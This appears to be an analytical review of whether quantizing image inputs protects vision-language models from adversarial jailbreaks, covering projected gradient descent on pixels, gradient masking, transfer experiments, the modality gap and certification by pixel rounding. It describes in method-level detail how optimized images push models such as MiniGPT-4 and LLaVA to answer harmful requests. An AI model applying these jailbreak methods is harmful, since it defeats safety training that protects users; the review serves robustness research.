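# Does discretizing model inputs restore robustness against adaptive attackers?

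## How images enter a language model, and what it means to discretize them

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images along with text and replies in text. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but an attacker can often use an image to get past the refusal. If the attacker slightly changes the pixels of an ordinary photograph in a computer-optimized pattern, the model may answer a request it would otherwise decline. Some researchers blame the form in which images reach the language model. Text arrives as a sequence of items from a fixed list, while an image arrives as vectors of real numbers, which are convenient to optimize because they can vary smoothly. One proposed remedy is discretization (also known as quantization), which replaces each value or vector with a member of a finite set so that images, like text, are built from a fixed list of items.

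### From pixels to visual tokens

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant), an open model that joins an existing image network to an existing language model. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) still presents LLaVA as a minimal template for models of this kind. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes its successor, LLaVA-1.5, which takes an image of 336 by 336 pixels. Each pixel has three color values, so the image is a list of 338,688 numbers.

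A vision encoder first processes those numbers. LLaVA uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and computes a vector for each one. At this resolution, the patches form a 24 by 24 grid, which gives 576 vectors (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026).

The language model cannot use these vectors directly, because it works with word embeddings: for every entry in its vocabulary it stores one vector, and it represents a sentence as the corresponding series of vectors. A connector bridges the gap. In the original LLaVA the connector was a single matrix that multiplied each patch vector and gave it the same number of dimensions as a word embedding. LLaVA-1.5 has a small two-layer network in that position. The vectors that come out are the visual tokens. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Q-MLLM*, write the whole path in a few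 symbols:

Z = F_v(image), H_v = F_p(Z), answer = F_LLM(Concat(H_v, H_t))

Here F_v is the encoder, Z holds the 576 patch vectors of 1,024 numbers each, F_p is the connector, H_v holds the visual tokens, and H_t holds the embeddings of the user's words. "Concat" means that the model joins the two sequences end to end and processes them together.

A text position can hold only one of the tens of thousands of vectors in the model's vocabulary, while a visual token can be any vector that the encoder and connector can produce. Training doesn't push visual tokens towards the embeddings of particular words either. In the first stage of LLaVA's training, Liu and colleagues froze the encoder and the language model and adjusted only the connector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, so that the language model would write the right caption. The connector could put its vectors anywhere that led to that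 caption.

### Images as codes

Other models insert a codebook, a stored list of vectors, between the image and the language model. The idea of a learned codebook inside a neural network goes back to van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*. Their encoder computes a vector h for each location in the image. A vector quantizer then compares h with every codeword e₁, …, e_K in the codebook and keeps the nearest:

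q(h) = e_k, where k is the index that minimizes ‖h − e_k‖

Discretization discards everything about h except which codeword was closest. In one experiment, an image of 128 by 128 pixels became a 32 by 32 grid of indices into a list of 512 codewords, which took up about 1/43 as many bits as the original. A second network reconstructed the image from the indices with only slight blurring.

A discrete image tokenizer is an encoder and codebook of this sort. It turns an image into a sequence of codes, as a text tokenizer turns a sentence into a sequence of numbers. The language model can then treat the codes as additional vocabulary. *MoETok* (2026), for example, adds visual codes to the vocabulary of an existing language model and trains it to predict the next token in both text and images. Chameleon, an earlier model, represents a 512-by-512 image as 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 8,192, according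 to *MoMa* (2024).

The survey *Discrete Tokenization for Multimodal LLMs* (2025) says discrete images are appealing because they fit the machinery that already exists for text. Security was not the main reason for building models this way. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes widespread doubt that a finite codebook can hold enough of an image's detail. Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?*, largely resolved this doubt by giving each patch several codes instead of one. With L codebooks of C entries each, a patch carries L · log₂C bits. Increasing the number of 16,384-entry codebooks from one to eight raised a model's average score on eight image-understanding tests from 51.2 to 64.0, and their full-scale model competes with Qwen3-VL, a strong model with continuous visual tokens.

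Eight codebooks of 16,384 entries give 112 bits per patch, or about 5 × 10³³ possible combinations. That set is finite, but its size is a drawback for robustness. The word "continuous" is also imprecise, since a digital image stores each color value as one of 256 levels. Zou and colleagues note that pixels, encoder features and codes are all finite-bit representations inside a computer. Models with continuous and discrete visual tokens therefore differ in how coarsely they round and where, and a defense has to get its benefit from one of those two differences.

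### The attacker and the tests

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning system produce a wrong output. The problem is much older than vision-language models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's terminology guide, mentions altered images that made vision systems mistake stop signs for speed limit signs and sent autonomous vehicles into oncoming lanes.

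Researchers usually require the altered image x′ to stay close to an original image x. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the general condition as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures distance and ε is the perturbation budget. For images, D is usually the largest change to any single pixel value. With ε = 8/255, each color value can change by up to 8, so a value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Carlini and colleagues concede that the condition is narrow, since real attackers need not respect it, but they defend it as a minimum because a system that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings.

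The standard method for finding such an image is projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it as

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

L is a number the attacker wants to increase. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, how fast L would rise if that value went up a little. The attacker moves each value by a small amount α in the direction that raises L, and the projection Π then moves any value that has changed by more than the budget allows back to the limit. The attacker repeats this many times because a single step rarely achieves much.

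When the target is a classifier, L measures how wrong the label is. An attacker targeting a vision-language model can instead aim for a jailbreak, which means getting around the restrictions that training has placed on what the model will say. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, collected 66 derogatory sentences and took as L the log-probability that the model would produce them when shown the image. They could compute the gradient of L with respect to the pixels because every step from image to answer probability is differentiable. After 5,000 iterations, they had an image that drew out other harmful content as well as sentences like the 66. For example, a photograph of a panda altered within a budget of 16/255 led the open model MiniGPT-4 to follow a range of harmful instructions that it normally refused, including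 requests for advice on murder, a topic absent from the 66 sentences.

Qi and colleagues worked mainly as white-box attackers, meaning they had the model's weights and could compute gradients. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and has to query the model, or prepare an image against a different model and hope it transfers. Tests of defenses normally assume a white-box attacker who also knows how the defense works. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about its design is public. Zhao and colleagues adopt the white-box setting for their own defense, so it is fair to test discretization in that setting.

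A static test runs a defense against fixed inputs, or against attacks that nobody has redesigned for it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the particular defense, works out why existing attacks fail against it and changes them accordingly. The two can give very different results because most inputs are harmless, while robustness depends on the worst input within the budget. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an adversary would search for it deliberately. They consider static tests to be of "very limited utility". Even sincere attempts at adaptive testing often fall short. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around thirteen published defenses whose designers had tried to evaluate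 them adaptively.

### Why a quantizer has no useful gradient

The simplest quantizer rounds a number to the nearest integer. It rounds both 2.30 and 2.31 to 2, so the slope there is zero. Between 2.49 and 2.51, the output jumps from 2 to 3. *Lossy Image Compression with Compressive Autoencoders* (2017) states that the derivative of rounding is zero everywhere except at such jumps, where it is undefined.

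A vector quantizer behaves the same way in more dimensions. Its codewords divide the space into cells, each containing all the points closer to one codeword than to any other. The output is constant throughout a cell, so its derivative there is zero. The gradient is therefore zero "almost everywhere", meaning everywhere except on the boundaries between cells, which have no volume, so a vector picked at random practically never lands on one.

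The chain rule computes the gradient with respect to the pixels as a product of derivatives, one for each stage of the model. If one derivative is zero, so is the gradient. Projected gradient descent updates the image using the sign of the gradient, which is then also zero, so x_{t+1} equals x_t. An attacker who runs the standard algorithm on such a model still has the original photograph after any number of steps.

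A zero gradient is weak evidence that adversarial images are absent, even though it looks like a perfect defense. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, point out that even a small shift near the boundary of a cell can change the code. The model's response to the image is therefore flat wherever one measures the slope, but it can jump at cell boundaries. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "shattered gradients" for cases in which a non-differentiable operation makes the gradient missing or incorrect. This is a form of gradient masking, in which a model appears robust because useful gradients are hidden, although adversarial inputs still exist.

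Designers of quantized models face the same obstacle, because they also need gradients to train the encoder that comes before the codebook. Van den Oord and colleagues note that their lookup step has "no real gradient" and copy the gradient across it unchanged, a trick known as the straight-through estimator. *Generalized Radius and Integrated Codebook Transforms for Differentiable Vector Quantization* (2026) lists several other common substitutes. So whoever trained a learned codebook has normally already found a way to optimize through it.

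### Four places to round

An image can be discretized at four points on its way into a language model. The earliest is at the pixels, where a defense can reduce the 256 levels of each color value to, say, 16 before the image reaches any network. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) counts defenses by Buckman and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues among those that discretize a classifier's input.

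A system can also round the encoder's features before they reach the language model. Discrete image tokenizers do this, and the language model then learns to work with the codes they produce. UniTok, a target of later attacks, is one such tokenizer.

A designer can instead leave the encoder and connector continuous and round the vectors that are about to enter the language model. Zhao and colleagues chose this position for Q-MLLM. Each of the 576 patch vectors passes through a projection into the language model's space, and a quantizer then swaps it for the nearest entry of a codebook. Text-space projection belongs at the same point, with the model's own vocabulary as the codebook: it replaces a visual token by the embedding of the nearest word, or by a weighted mix of such embeddings. (The mix is discretization only in a loose sense, because the weights can still vary smoothly.)

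Finally, a system can convert the image into text and show the language model only that text. Liu and colleagues did this when they prepared LLaVA's training data, because the version of GPT-4 they used could not accept images. They gave it captions and the coordinates of the objects in each picture. A caption is an extreme form of rounding, and the language model doesn't receive any details the caption omits.

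In all of these designs, the attacker supplies pixels, and the system computes any codes, embeddings or captions from them. The designs differ in how much computation comes before the rounding. There is none when the pixels themselves are rounded, but with a codebook after the encoder, the image first passes through a differentiable network. An attacker who may change each pixel by only 8/255 can use that network to move the vectors before the quantizer rounds them. How far the vectors move relative to the size of the quantizer's cells matters more than whether the list of codewords is finite.

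Mądry and colleagues distinguish a model that has no adversarial examples within the budget from one whose adversarial examples an adversary "cannot find easily". A vanishing gradient is at most evidence of the second. Carlini and colleagues note that gradient masking may make optimization-based attacks fail without shrinking the space of adversarial perturbations. An evaluation of rounding in a vision-language model therefore has to establish whether any image within the budget still gets a harmful request answered and, if so, how much work an attacker needs to find one when ordinary gradients no longer help.

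## Comparisons and correlations that point to continuous inputs as the cause

Researchers who blame continuous inputs for image jailbreaks usually have evidence for one of two narrower claims. The claim that discretizing inputs would fix the problem is a third one, and it needs its own evidence.

- **Claim A:** continuous inputs make it cheap to search for an attack.
- **Claim B:** visual tokens lie away from the word embeddings that safety training covered, so refusals learned on text work less well when an image is present.
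- **Claim C:** discretizing the visual input is therefore enough to restore robustness.

Qi and colleagues hold claim A, calling visual input "a weak link" because it is continuous and high-dimensional. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) also hold it in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, where they write that adversarial images are "orders of magnitude simpler to create" than adversarial text. Neither team proposes discretization as a defense. Claim B comes mainly from later papers on the "modality gap", the separation between image and text vectors inside a model. Zhao and colleagues make both claims in arguing for Q-MLLM. They name continuous representations and the poor transfer of text safety as the two "core weaknesses" that Q-MLLM should fix, and they expect a codebook to supply "robust discrete tokens".

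Continuous inputs may reduce robustness because they make the attacker's search easier, or because they can lie far from word embeddings, which can do harm even without an attacker. Evidence for either explanation doesn't show whether discretizing inputs works against an attacker who knows about the quantizer, as it must to restore robustness.

### Images against text in 2023

Qi and colleagues made the best-matched early comparison, using the 13-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4, which turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 32 visual tokens. For the text attack, they replaced those 32 vectors with the embeddings of 32 text tokens and searched for the tokens that made 66 derogatory sentences most probable, the same sentences the image attack targeted. The text search ran for as many iterations as the image attack, but it had to try substitutions instead of following a gradient, and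 it took about 12 times as much computation. It still did worse on this objective than an image attack that could change each pixel value by at most 16/255.

They then paired each result with 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten answers to each, and counted by hand how many complied. The figures are percentages:

| Input | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
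|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image, no attack | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Optimized image, 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Optimized image, 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 |
| Optimized image, 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 |
| Optimized image, no limit | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |
| Optimized text, 32 tokens | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 |

The unlimited image beats the text in every column. The text does nearly as well as the most tightly limited image (16/255) on identity attacks and better on disinformation. The two are about even on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts chosen to provoke toxic continuations, where 54.8% of outputs were toxic with the optimized text and 53.6% with the image.

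In the violence column, the text attack unexpectedly scores far below the row with no attack. The no-attack row includes an ordinary photograph, while the text attack removes the image, and the comparison has no row with neither an attack nor an image. Some of the apparent advantage of images may therefore come from having any image in the prompt, optimized or not.

Carlini and colleagues attacked text and images separately and found a starker contrast. For text, they used two existing search methods, ARCA and GBDA, to change up to 30 tokens of a conversation so that the model would produce a chosen toxic phrase. The highest success rate against Vicuna, a chat model tuned to avoid such output, was 8%. For images, they ran projected gradient descent for at most 500 steps, starting from random noise and with practically no limit on the perturbation. They succeeded every time on MiniGPT-4, LLaVA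 and LLaMA Adapter, another open vision-language model. Success meant only that a toxic phrase appeared in the output, which is easier to achieve than getting useful help with a crime.

They did not conclude that text was safe, because they had tested the text attacks on problems known to have solutions, and the attacks usually failed. Using GPT-2, a small older model, they took text whose continuation is nearly certain, such as "Barack", which "Obama" almost always follows. They tried putting up to a million short token sequences in front of it and recorded any that produced a rare continuation. Then they ran the attacks to find a sequence that produced the same rare continuation. ARCA succeeded in only 11.1% of cases and GBDA in 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, the rates rose to 30.6% and 9.5%.

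This experiment supports claim A and undermines claim C. Discrete input made adversarial inputs hard to find with the tools of the time, but they still existed, and low attack success rates hid them, much as a vanishing gradient can. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would succeed against aligned models. Qi and colleagues similarly wrote that better discrete optimization might narrow the gap they had measured.

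Both papers date from June 2023, and their text results are outdated because a stronger text attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), appeared soon afterwards. GCG searched over about 20 tokens and found strings that jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, as Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues recount in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024). The early results are still good evidence that gradient descent on pixels was easier than the discrete searches then available, but they don't measure how much protection discreteness gives against a good discrete search.

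### Whether optimized images transfer to other models

In the attacks above, the attacker had access to the model's weights. Against closed models, image attacks appeared for a while to work less well than text attacks, although one would expect them to work better if images were simply the more vulnerable input.

Schaeffer and colleagues studied more than 40 open vision-language models, most of them from Prismatic, a suite whose models differ in vision encoder, language model and training data. An optimized image always jailbroke the model it was made for, in under 500 gradient steps, whether or not the language model had received safety training. The same image had almost no effect on other models, including those with the same encoder or the same language model. Optimizing one image against eight models at once took about as many steps as optimizing it against one, and the image still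 failed on every model outside the eight.

Images did transfer between models that were near-copies of each other. In one test, the target models started from the same weights as the attacked model but were trained on some additional data. Claude 3 Opus rated how harmful and helpful the answers were. The attack raised that score from about 15% to between 40% and 60% on the targets, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. An image optimized against eight close relatives of a target came near the maximum for most targets.

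Qi and colleagues had earlier reported some transfer among three models. Their best image from MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic outputs from 34.2% to 57.5% on InstructBLIP and from 9.2% to 17.9% on LLaVA. Most of the conflict with Schaeffer and colleagues comes from using different measures, because Schaeffer and colleagues don't consider more toxic wording a full jailbreak.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation that bears directly on continuity. Suppose one network computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input and the readout w maps that representation to the output. A second network computes the same function from a rotated representation, Q⁻¹φ(x), with readout Qᵀw. Any change to the input x affects both outputs equally, but a vector δ added to the internal representation changes the first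 output by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ).

If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, and δ is the best attack of its size on the first network, then its effect on the second network is on average about √(2/(πH)) times as large, and is as likely to work against the attacker as for them. With H = 4,096, a common width for a language model of 7 billion parameters, the effect is about 1.2% as large. Real networks differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, but the example shows how an attack can succeed on one model and fail on another that computes the same function.

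On their account, text is an input that all these models share, while an image acts more like a vector added inside one particular model, because each connector places images differently. They tested this on text-only language models with soft prompts, which are series of freely chosen vectors (80 here) placed before a request instead of words. Some soft prompts jailbroke the attacked model, but very few had any effect on independently trained ones. Since these models had no images, encoder or visual training, continuous vectors alone produced the pattern seen with images. However, the soft-prompt attacks varied a lot with the random seed, which limits the conclusion. In a separate test, text suffixes optimized on two Prismatic models had success rates from 0 to 100% on 14 others.

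For a black-box attacker in 2024, then, the discrete channel was often more useful. The poor transfer of images has since turned out to be a limitation of the earlier attacks. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) report a single image, optimized on one open model, that works on other models and across many harmful requests. They attribute the earlier failures to overfitting. Schaeffer and colleagues had said explicitly that they were not claiming such attacks don't exist.

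### The modality gap

Claim B starts from a failure that involves no optimization. *VLM-GUARD* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to 15% of 100 malicious instructions when they were presented as plain text, and to 34% when a blank image was attached. The paper attributes the increase to the modality gap. In a two-dimensional plot of the model's internal states, harmful and harmless requests form largely separate groups when there is no image, and the blank image blurs the separation.

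Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, tried to measure the relationship. They used an existing measure called the modality integration rate (MIR):

MIR = log Σ_k FID(ω(α_k f_k^v), ω(α_k f_k^t))

For each layer k of the language model, f_k^v is the set of vectors at image positions and f_k^t the set at text positions. The factor α_k rescales both so that text vectors have an average length of 1, and ω removes outliers. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, then compares the two clouds of vectors by their means μ and covariances Σ:

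FID = ‖μ_v − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_v + Σ_t − 2(Σ_vΣ_t)^½)

MIR is zero when the means and covariances of the image and text vectors match, so a higher MIR means that the vectors remain further apart as they pass through the model. The formula has no term for whether the image vectors come from a finite list.

Yang and colleagues compared MIR with the unsafe rate, the share of answers a judge model labels harmful, on 750 harmful prompts paired with related photographs from the web. The correlation was 0.71 with MIR measured after fine-tuning and 0.78 with MIR measured after connector-only pretraining. The two MIR measurements correlated at 0.93, so models that had a large gap after pretraining tended to keep it after fine-tuning.

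These figures come from a small number of models. The paper's appendix lists MIR for six checkpoints. Four of them come from just two pretrained models, each fine-tuned in two ways, so each pair shares a pretraining value. A fifth is the paper's own model, which was trained to have a small gap. If the correlations rest on these six, chance is a serious rival explanation. With six independent points and no real relationship, a correlation of at least 0.71 in either direction would appear about 11% of the time, and one of at least 0.78 about 7% of the time. These six points aren't independent. The checkpoints also differ in size and training data, and the two 13-billion-parameter LLaVA models have smaller gaps than their 7-billion-parameter counterparts. A correlation like this can be a reason to run an experiment that changes the gap, but it can't show that the gap is the cause.

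Yang and colleagues did run the experiment, and it is better evidence than the correlations. In the original LLaVA, the distance between image and text embeddings was more than 30 times the distance between text embeddings. Their method, ReGap, adds a penalty to pretraining equal to the average squared distance between every image token and every text token of the same image-caption pair:

L_total = L_pre + α · (1/mn) Σ_a Σ_b ‖f_a^v − f_b^t‖²

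L_pre is the usual captioning loss, m and n are the numbers of image and text tokens, and α keeps the penalty from outweighing the captioning loss. The penalty trains the connector to place images near words.

On a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the unsafe rate fell from 68.3% to 52.0% on the web photographs and from 59.1% to 48.0% on adversarial images made with a method adapted from Qi and colleagues. It barely changed on FigStep, which puts the harmful request into the picture as typed words (59.0% before, 58.8% after). The average over seven test sets fell from 50.4% to 44.8%, while the text-only language model's average was 12.4%.

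MiniGPT-4 dropped much more on adversarial images, from 59.5% to 14.8%. The version tested was trained on only part of its intended data and could not follow the instructions in two of the other benchmarks, so the result may not carry over to a more capable model.

These results support a moderate form of claim B, that moving visual tokens towards words makes some models safer. They are not evidence for discretization itself, because ReGap leaves every visual token continuous. The steering method in *VLM-GUARD* also works on continuous vectors. It adjusts the model's internal states in a direction associated with refusal, and it cut the success rate with a blank image from 34% to 6%. Neither result shows what happens when an attacker optimizes an image against the repaired model.

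### What else differs between images and text

Image and text attacks differ in several ways at once, including the size of the search space. Qi and colleagues matched the number of tokens, but they note that a 224-by-224 image has about 10^362,507 possible pixel settings, while 32 words from a dictionary of 10,000 have 10^128 combinations. A budget of 16/255 allows at most 33 values per color channel, which still leaves up to about 10^228,600 images. Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar calculation for their own attacks and suggest that the number of possible images may explain why one image could jailbreak eight models as quickly as a single model.

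All of these counts are finite, and the attacker's advantage in them comes from the number of values that can change. Continuity adds a gradient, which the attacker can use to work out how to change all of them together. The experiments on images and text vary both the number of values and continuity, so they can't separate the two effects.

Image and text attacks also often control different numbers of token positions. An image takes up 576 positions in LLaVA-1.5, whereas the text attacks above used 20 to 32. An attacker who controls more positions has more influence over the model's output, whatever those positions contain.

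Safety training is another difference, because developers train refusals mostly on text, and adding vision can weaken those refusals. *PolyJailbreak* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna, the language model it was built from, on 400 harmful requests in text alone. LLaVA gave harmful answers to 35.0% and Vicuna to 28.8%, averaged over three kinds of preceding conversation. No image was present, so the difference must come from the visual fine-tuning or something else in the conversion from Vicuna to LLaVA. ReGap's text-only reference is also the original language model, so some of the gap between 50.4% and 12.4% may be damage to the language model that no rearrangement of visual tokens would undo. The blank-image comparison in *VLM-GUARD* avoids this problem by using the same model with and without an image.

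Models with continuous inputs also differ in how vulnerable they are. Carlini and colleagues measured how far their successful attack images had moved from the starting noise, and found a mean distance of 0.86 for LLaVA, 2.51 for the instruction-tuned MiniGPT-4 and 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter. They describe LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable, although these averages differ by a factor of about 3 to 4.5. By either figure, design choices other than continuity substantially affected vulnerability.

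Isolating the effect of continuity would require training two models with the same encoder, language model, data and safety training, adding a quantizer to only one, and attacking each with a method designed for it. Comparing images and text on Chameleon, which receives both as discrete tokens, removes the difference in continuity but keeps the other differences between them. The nearest-word replacement tried in the paper on ETA, another defense for vision-language models, changes both the position and the discreteness of visual tokens, so it can't be used to distinguish claim A from claim B.

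The step to claim C has a further weakness, because discreteness and closeness to words are separate properties. ReGap produces visual tokens that are closer to words but still continuous. A learned codebook has finitely many entries, but they may lie anywhere in the embedding space, including regions that safety training did not cover. Projecting inputs onto the model's own vocabulary would make them both discrete and close to words, but text-only language models already receive only word embeddings, and GCG still jailbroke them.

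## Mathematical analysis: what rounding can and cannot guarantee

Rounding defeats an attack if it removes the attacker's change to the input. That depends on how close the original value is to a rounding boundary and how far the attacker can move the value.

### One pixel value

Suppose a defense rounds every color value between 0 and 255 to the nearest of eight evenly spaced levels. The levels are about 36.4 apart, with a boundary halfway between each pair of neighbors. A value of 110 rounds to 109.3. If an attacker may change it by up to 8, every value they can reach, from 102 to 118, also rounds to 109.3, so the change has no effect. A value of 95 rounds to 109.3 too, but the nearest boundary is at 91.1. If the attacker lowers the value to 87, it rounds to 72.9 instead, so a change of 8 before rounding becomes a change of 36.4 after it.

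A value can cross a boundary if it starts within 8 units of that boundary. Each of the seven boundaries therefore has a window 16 units wide, and together the windows cover 112 of the 255 units. If all values are equally likely, the attacker can push about 44% of them across a boundary.

Using fewer levels reduces that share but makes each jump larger. With two levels, the attacker can switch only 6% of values, but each one jumps by 255. With 16 levels, the attacker can switch 94% of them, by 17 each. In general, if the levels are s apart and the budget ε is less than s/2, the attacker can switch a share 2ε/s of the values by s each, which averages out to

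(2ε/s) · s = 2ε

With ε = 8 this is 16, the same as without rounding, when the attacker can move a value anywhere from 8 below the original to 8 above it. For evenly distributed values, rounding leaves the attacker's average range unchanged but concentrates it in the values near a boundary. Rounding therefore helps only if the images' values mostly stay away from the boundaries, or if the model tolerates a few large changes better than many small ones.

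### When rounding can certify a whole image

*Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) extends this reasoning to whole images. It treats two images as equivalent if rounding turns both into the same image. A classifier that sees only rounded images must give equivalent images the same label, so to change the label, an attacker has to produce an image that rounds to a different one.

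For each pixel xᵢ, let c* be the nearest codeword. Within a budget of ε, the attacker can only make the pixel round to a codeword c that satisfies

‖xᵢ − c‖ < ‖xᵢ − c*‖ + 2ε

The bound includes 2ε because the same change can move the pixel up to ε away from c* and up to ε closer to c. Multiplying the number of reachable codewords across all pixels gives the maximum number of rounded images the attacker can produce. If the classifier labels every one of them correctly, no attack within the budget can succeed. A proof of this kind is called a certificate.

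Chen and colleagues computed certificates for MNIST, a set of grayscale images of handwritten digits. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so two codewords are enough. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.1 (25.5/255), they certified 96.43% of 10,000 test images. The best earlier figure they cite is 94.18%, from a much more elaborate method.

The certified share falls to 69.01% at a budget of 0.15, 24.96% at 0.2 and 4.31% at 0.3. Most of that drop comes from a limit on how many rounded versions of each image the researchers checked. At 0.3, 95.67% of images had more possible versions than the limit of 2²⁵ (about 34 million), and the researchers found a wrong label for only 0.02% of images. When they attacked the defended model at the same budget, it classified 97.24% of images correctly. The true robust accuracy at 0.3 therefore lies between the certified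 lower bound of 4.31% and the attack's upper bound of 97.24%.

They also prove that rounding works under certain conditions. Suppose that images consist of a few true colors at least Γ apart, and that each pixel strays from its true color by at most Γ/8. Suppose also that the defender has found codewords within ν of the true colors, and that Γ is more than 16ν. Then an attacker with a budget of up to 5ν can't make any pixel round to the wrong codeword.

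For example, suppose the colors are 200 gray levels apart and ν = 10. A pixel may differ from its color by up to 25, the attacker may move it another 50, and its codeword may be off by 10, so the pixel ends up at most 85 from its own codeword. Every other codeword is at least 115 away, so the pixel still rounds to its own. The classifier still has to tolerate codeword errors of up to 10, but if it does, rounding makes it robust to attacks of up to 50, five times as large.

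### Why photographs fail the conditions

The proof depends on codewords that are far apart but still represent the images well. Chen and colleagues use an imaginary dataset of one-pixel images to show how these requirements can conflict. The pixel values range from 0 to 1, and this range is split into many narrow intervals that alternate between two classes. If there are only a few codewords, accuracy is poor because each one covers intervals of both classes. Accuracy can be good with about as many codewords as intervals, but the codewords are then so close together that a tiny change to the pixel switches the label.

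Real photographs pose a similar problem. The training images of CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 color photographs in ten categories, contain about four million distinct colors without clearly separated clusters. For the median CIFAR-10 image with 300 codewords, Chen and colleagues estimate that an attacker can reach 300²⁷⁶ equivalence classes, or about 10⁶⁸⁴. Their median of 47 for MNIST is the number of pixels, out of 784, that can flip. With two codewords per pixel, that gives 2⁴⁷ equivalence classes, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁴, which is far fewer than for CIFAR-10 but still many.

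They then attacked the defended classifiers, using a smooth approximation of the rounding step to compute gradients. The table gives some of their results for evenly spaced levels, in percent. Robust accuracy is the share of images still classified correctly under attack. Adversarial training means training a model on attacked images. In each case they added rounding after training, and 256 levels means no rounding.

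| Dataset and training | Budget | Levels | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 76.5/255 | 256 | 99.17 | 0.00 |
| MNIST, ordinary | 76.5/255 | 2 | 98.76 | 75.39 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 2/255 | 256 | 95.01 | 4.20 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 2/255 | 16 | 92.71 | 6.72 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 2/255 | 2 | 38.30 | 18.05 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 8/255 | 256 | 87.25 | 45.50 |
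| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 8/255 | 16 | 87.09 | 47.11 |

Rounding to two levels greatly improves robustness on MNIST with almost no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, rounding to 16 levels preserves most of the accuracy but adds little robustness, while rounding to two levels adds more robustness but severely reduces accuracy. Retraining the ordinary model on two-level images gave a better compromise, with 80.38% accuracy and 46.44% robust accuracy, but still only at a perturbation budget of 2/255. Choosing codewords to fit the dataset made little difference for the adversarially trained model, which reached 46.90% with 300 codewords.

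A classifier could in principle label all 10⁶⁸⁴ rounded images correctly, so the number of equivalence classes doesn't prove that an attack exists. Chen and colleagues also assume that an ordinarily trained classifier has small regions with wrong labels close to almost every image. If so, an attacker who can reach many classes will very probably find a mislabeled one. This argument is plausible but not a theorem, and it doesn't apply to a classifier that is already robust. Chen and colleagues also apply it to thermometer encoding, which rounds each value and writes the result as a string of ones and zeros.

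The argument also helps explain why a model adversarially retrained on CIFAR-10 images rounded to 50 codewords reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the training images but no more than 50% on test images. Retraining can correct the model's labels for rounded images near the training set, but a new photograph has different rounded images around it.

### Changing the codebook or adding noise

Feng, Feng and Prakash (2020) prove in *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness* that a fixed codebook can fail even on very simple images, using a version of MNIST in which digits and backgrounds can have many gray levels. For any fixed codebook, they find an image with one color at the midpoint between two codewords. The attacker leaves one pixel of that color unchanged and adds 1 to all the others, so rounding splits a uniform area into two colors.

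They propose choosing a codebook for each image instead. For a two-color image, their method puts the boundary halfway between the darkest and brightest pixels. If the colors are w apart, they stay separate under any pixel change smaller than w/4. For example, with grays of 100 and 200 and changes of up to 24, dark pixels stay at or below 124, bright pixels stay at or above 176, and the boundary stays between 126 and 174.

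The guarantee doesn't cover ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, Feng and colleagues combined their codebooks with blurring and adversarial training. This raised robust accuracy from 20.15% to 38.46% when the attack budget limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation, but only from 51.72% to 51.97% when it limited the change to each pixel value. On RESISC45, a set of remote-sensing images, robust accuracy under the per-pixel limit rose from 43.89% to 53.33%, although per-image codebooks without blurring reached 45.24%.

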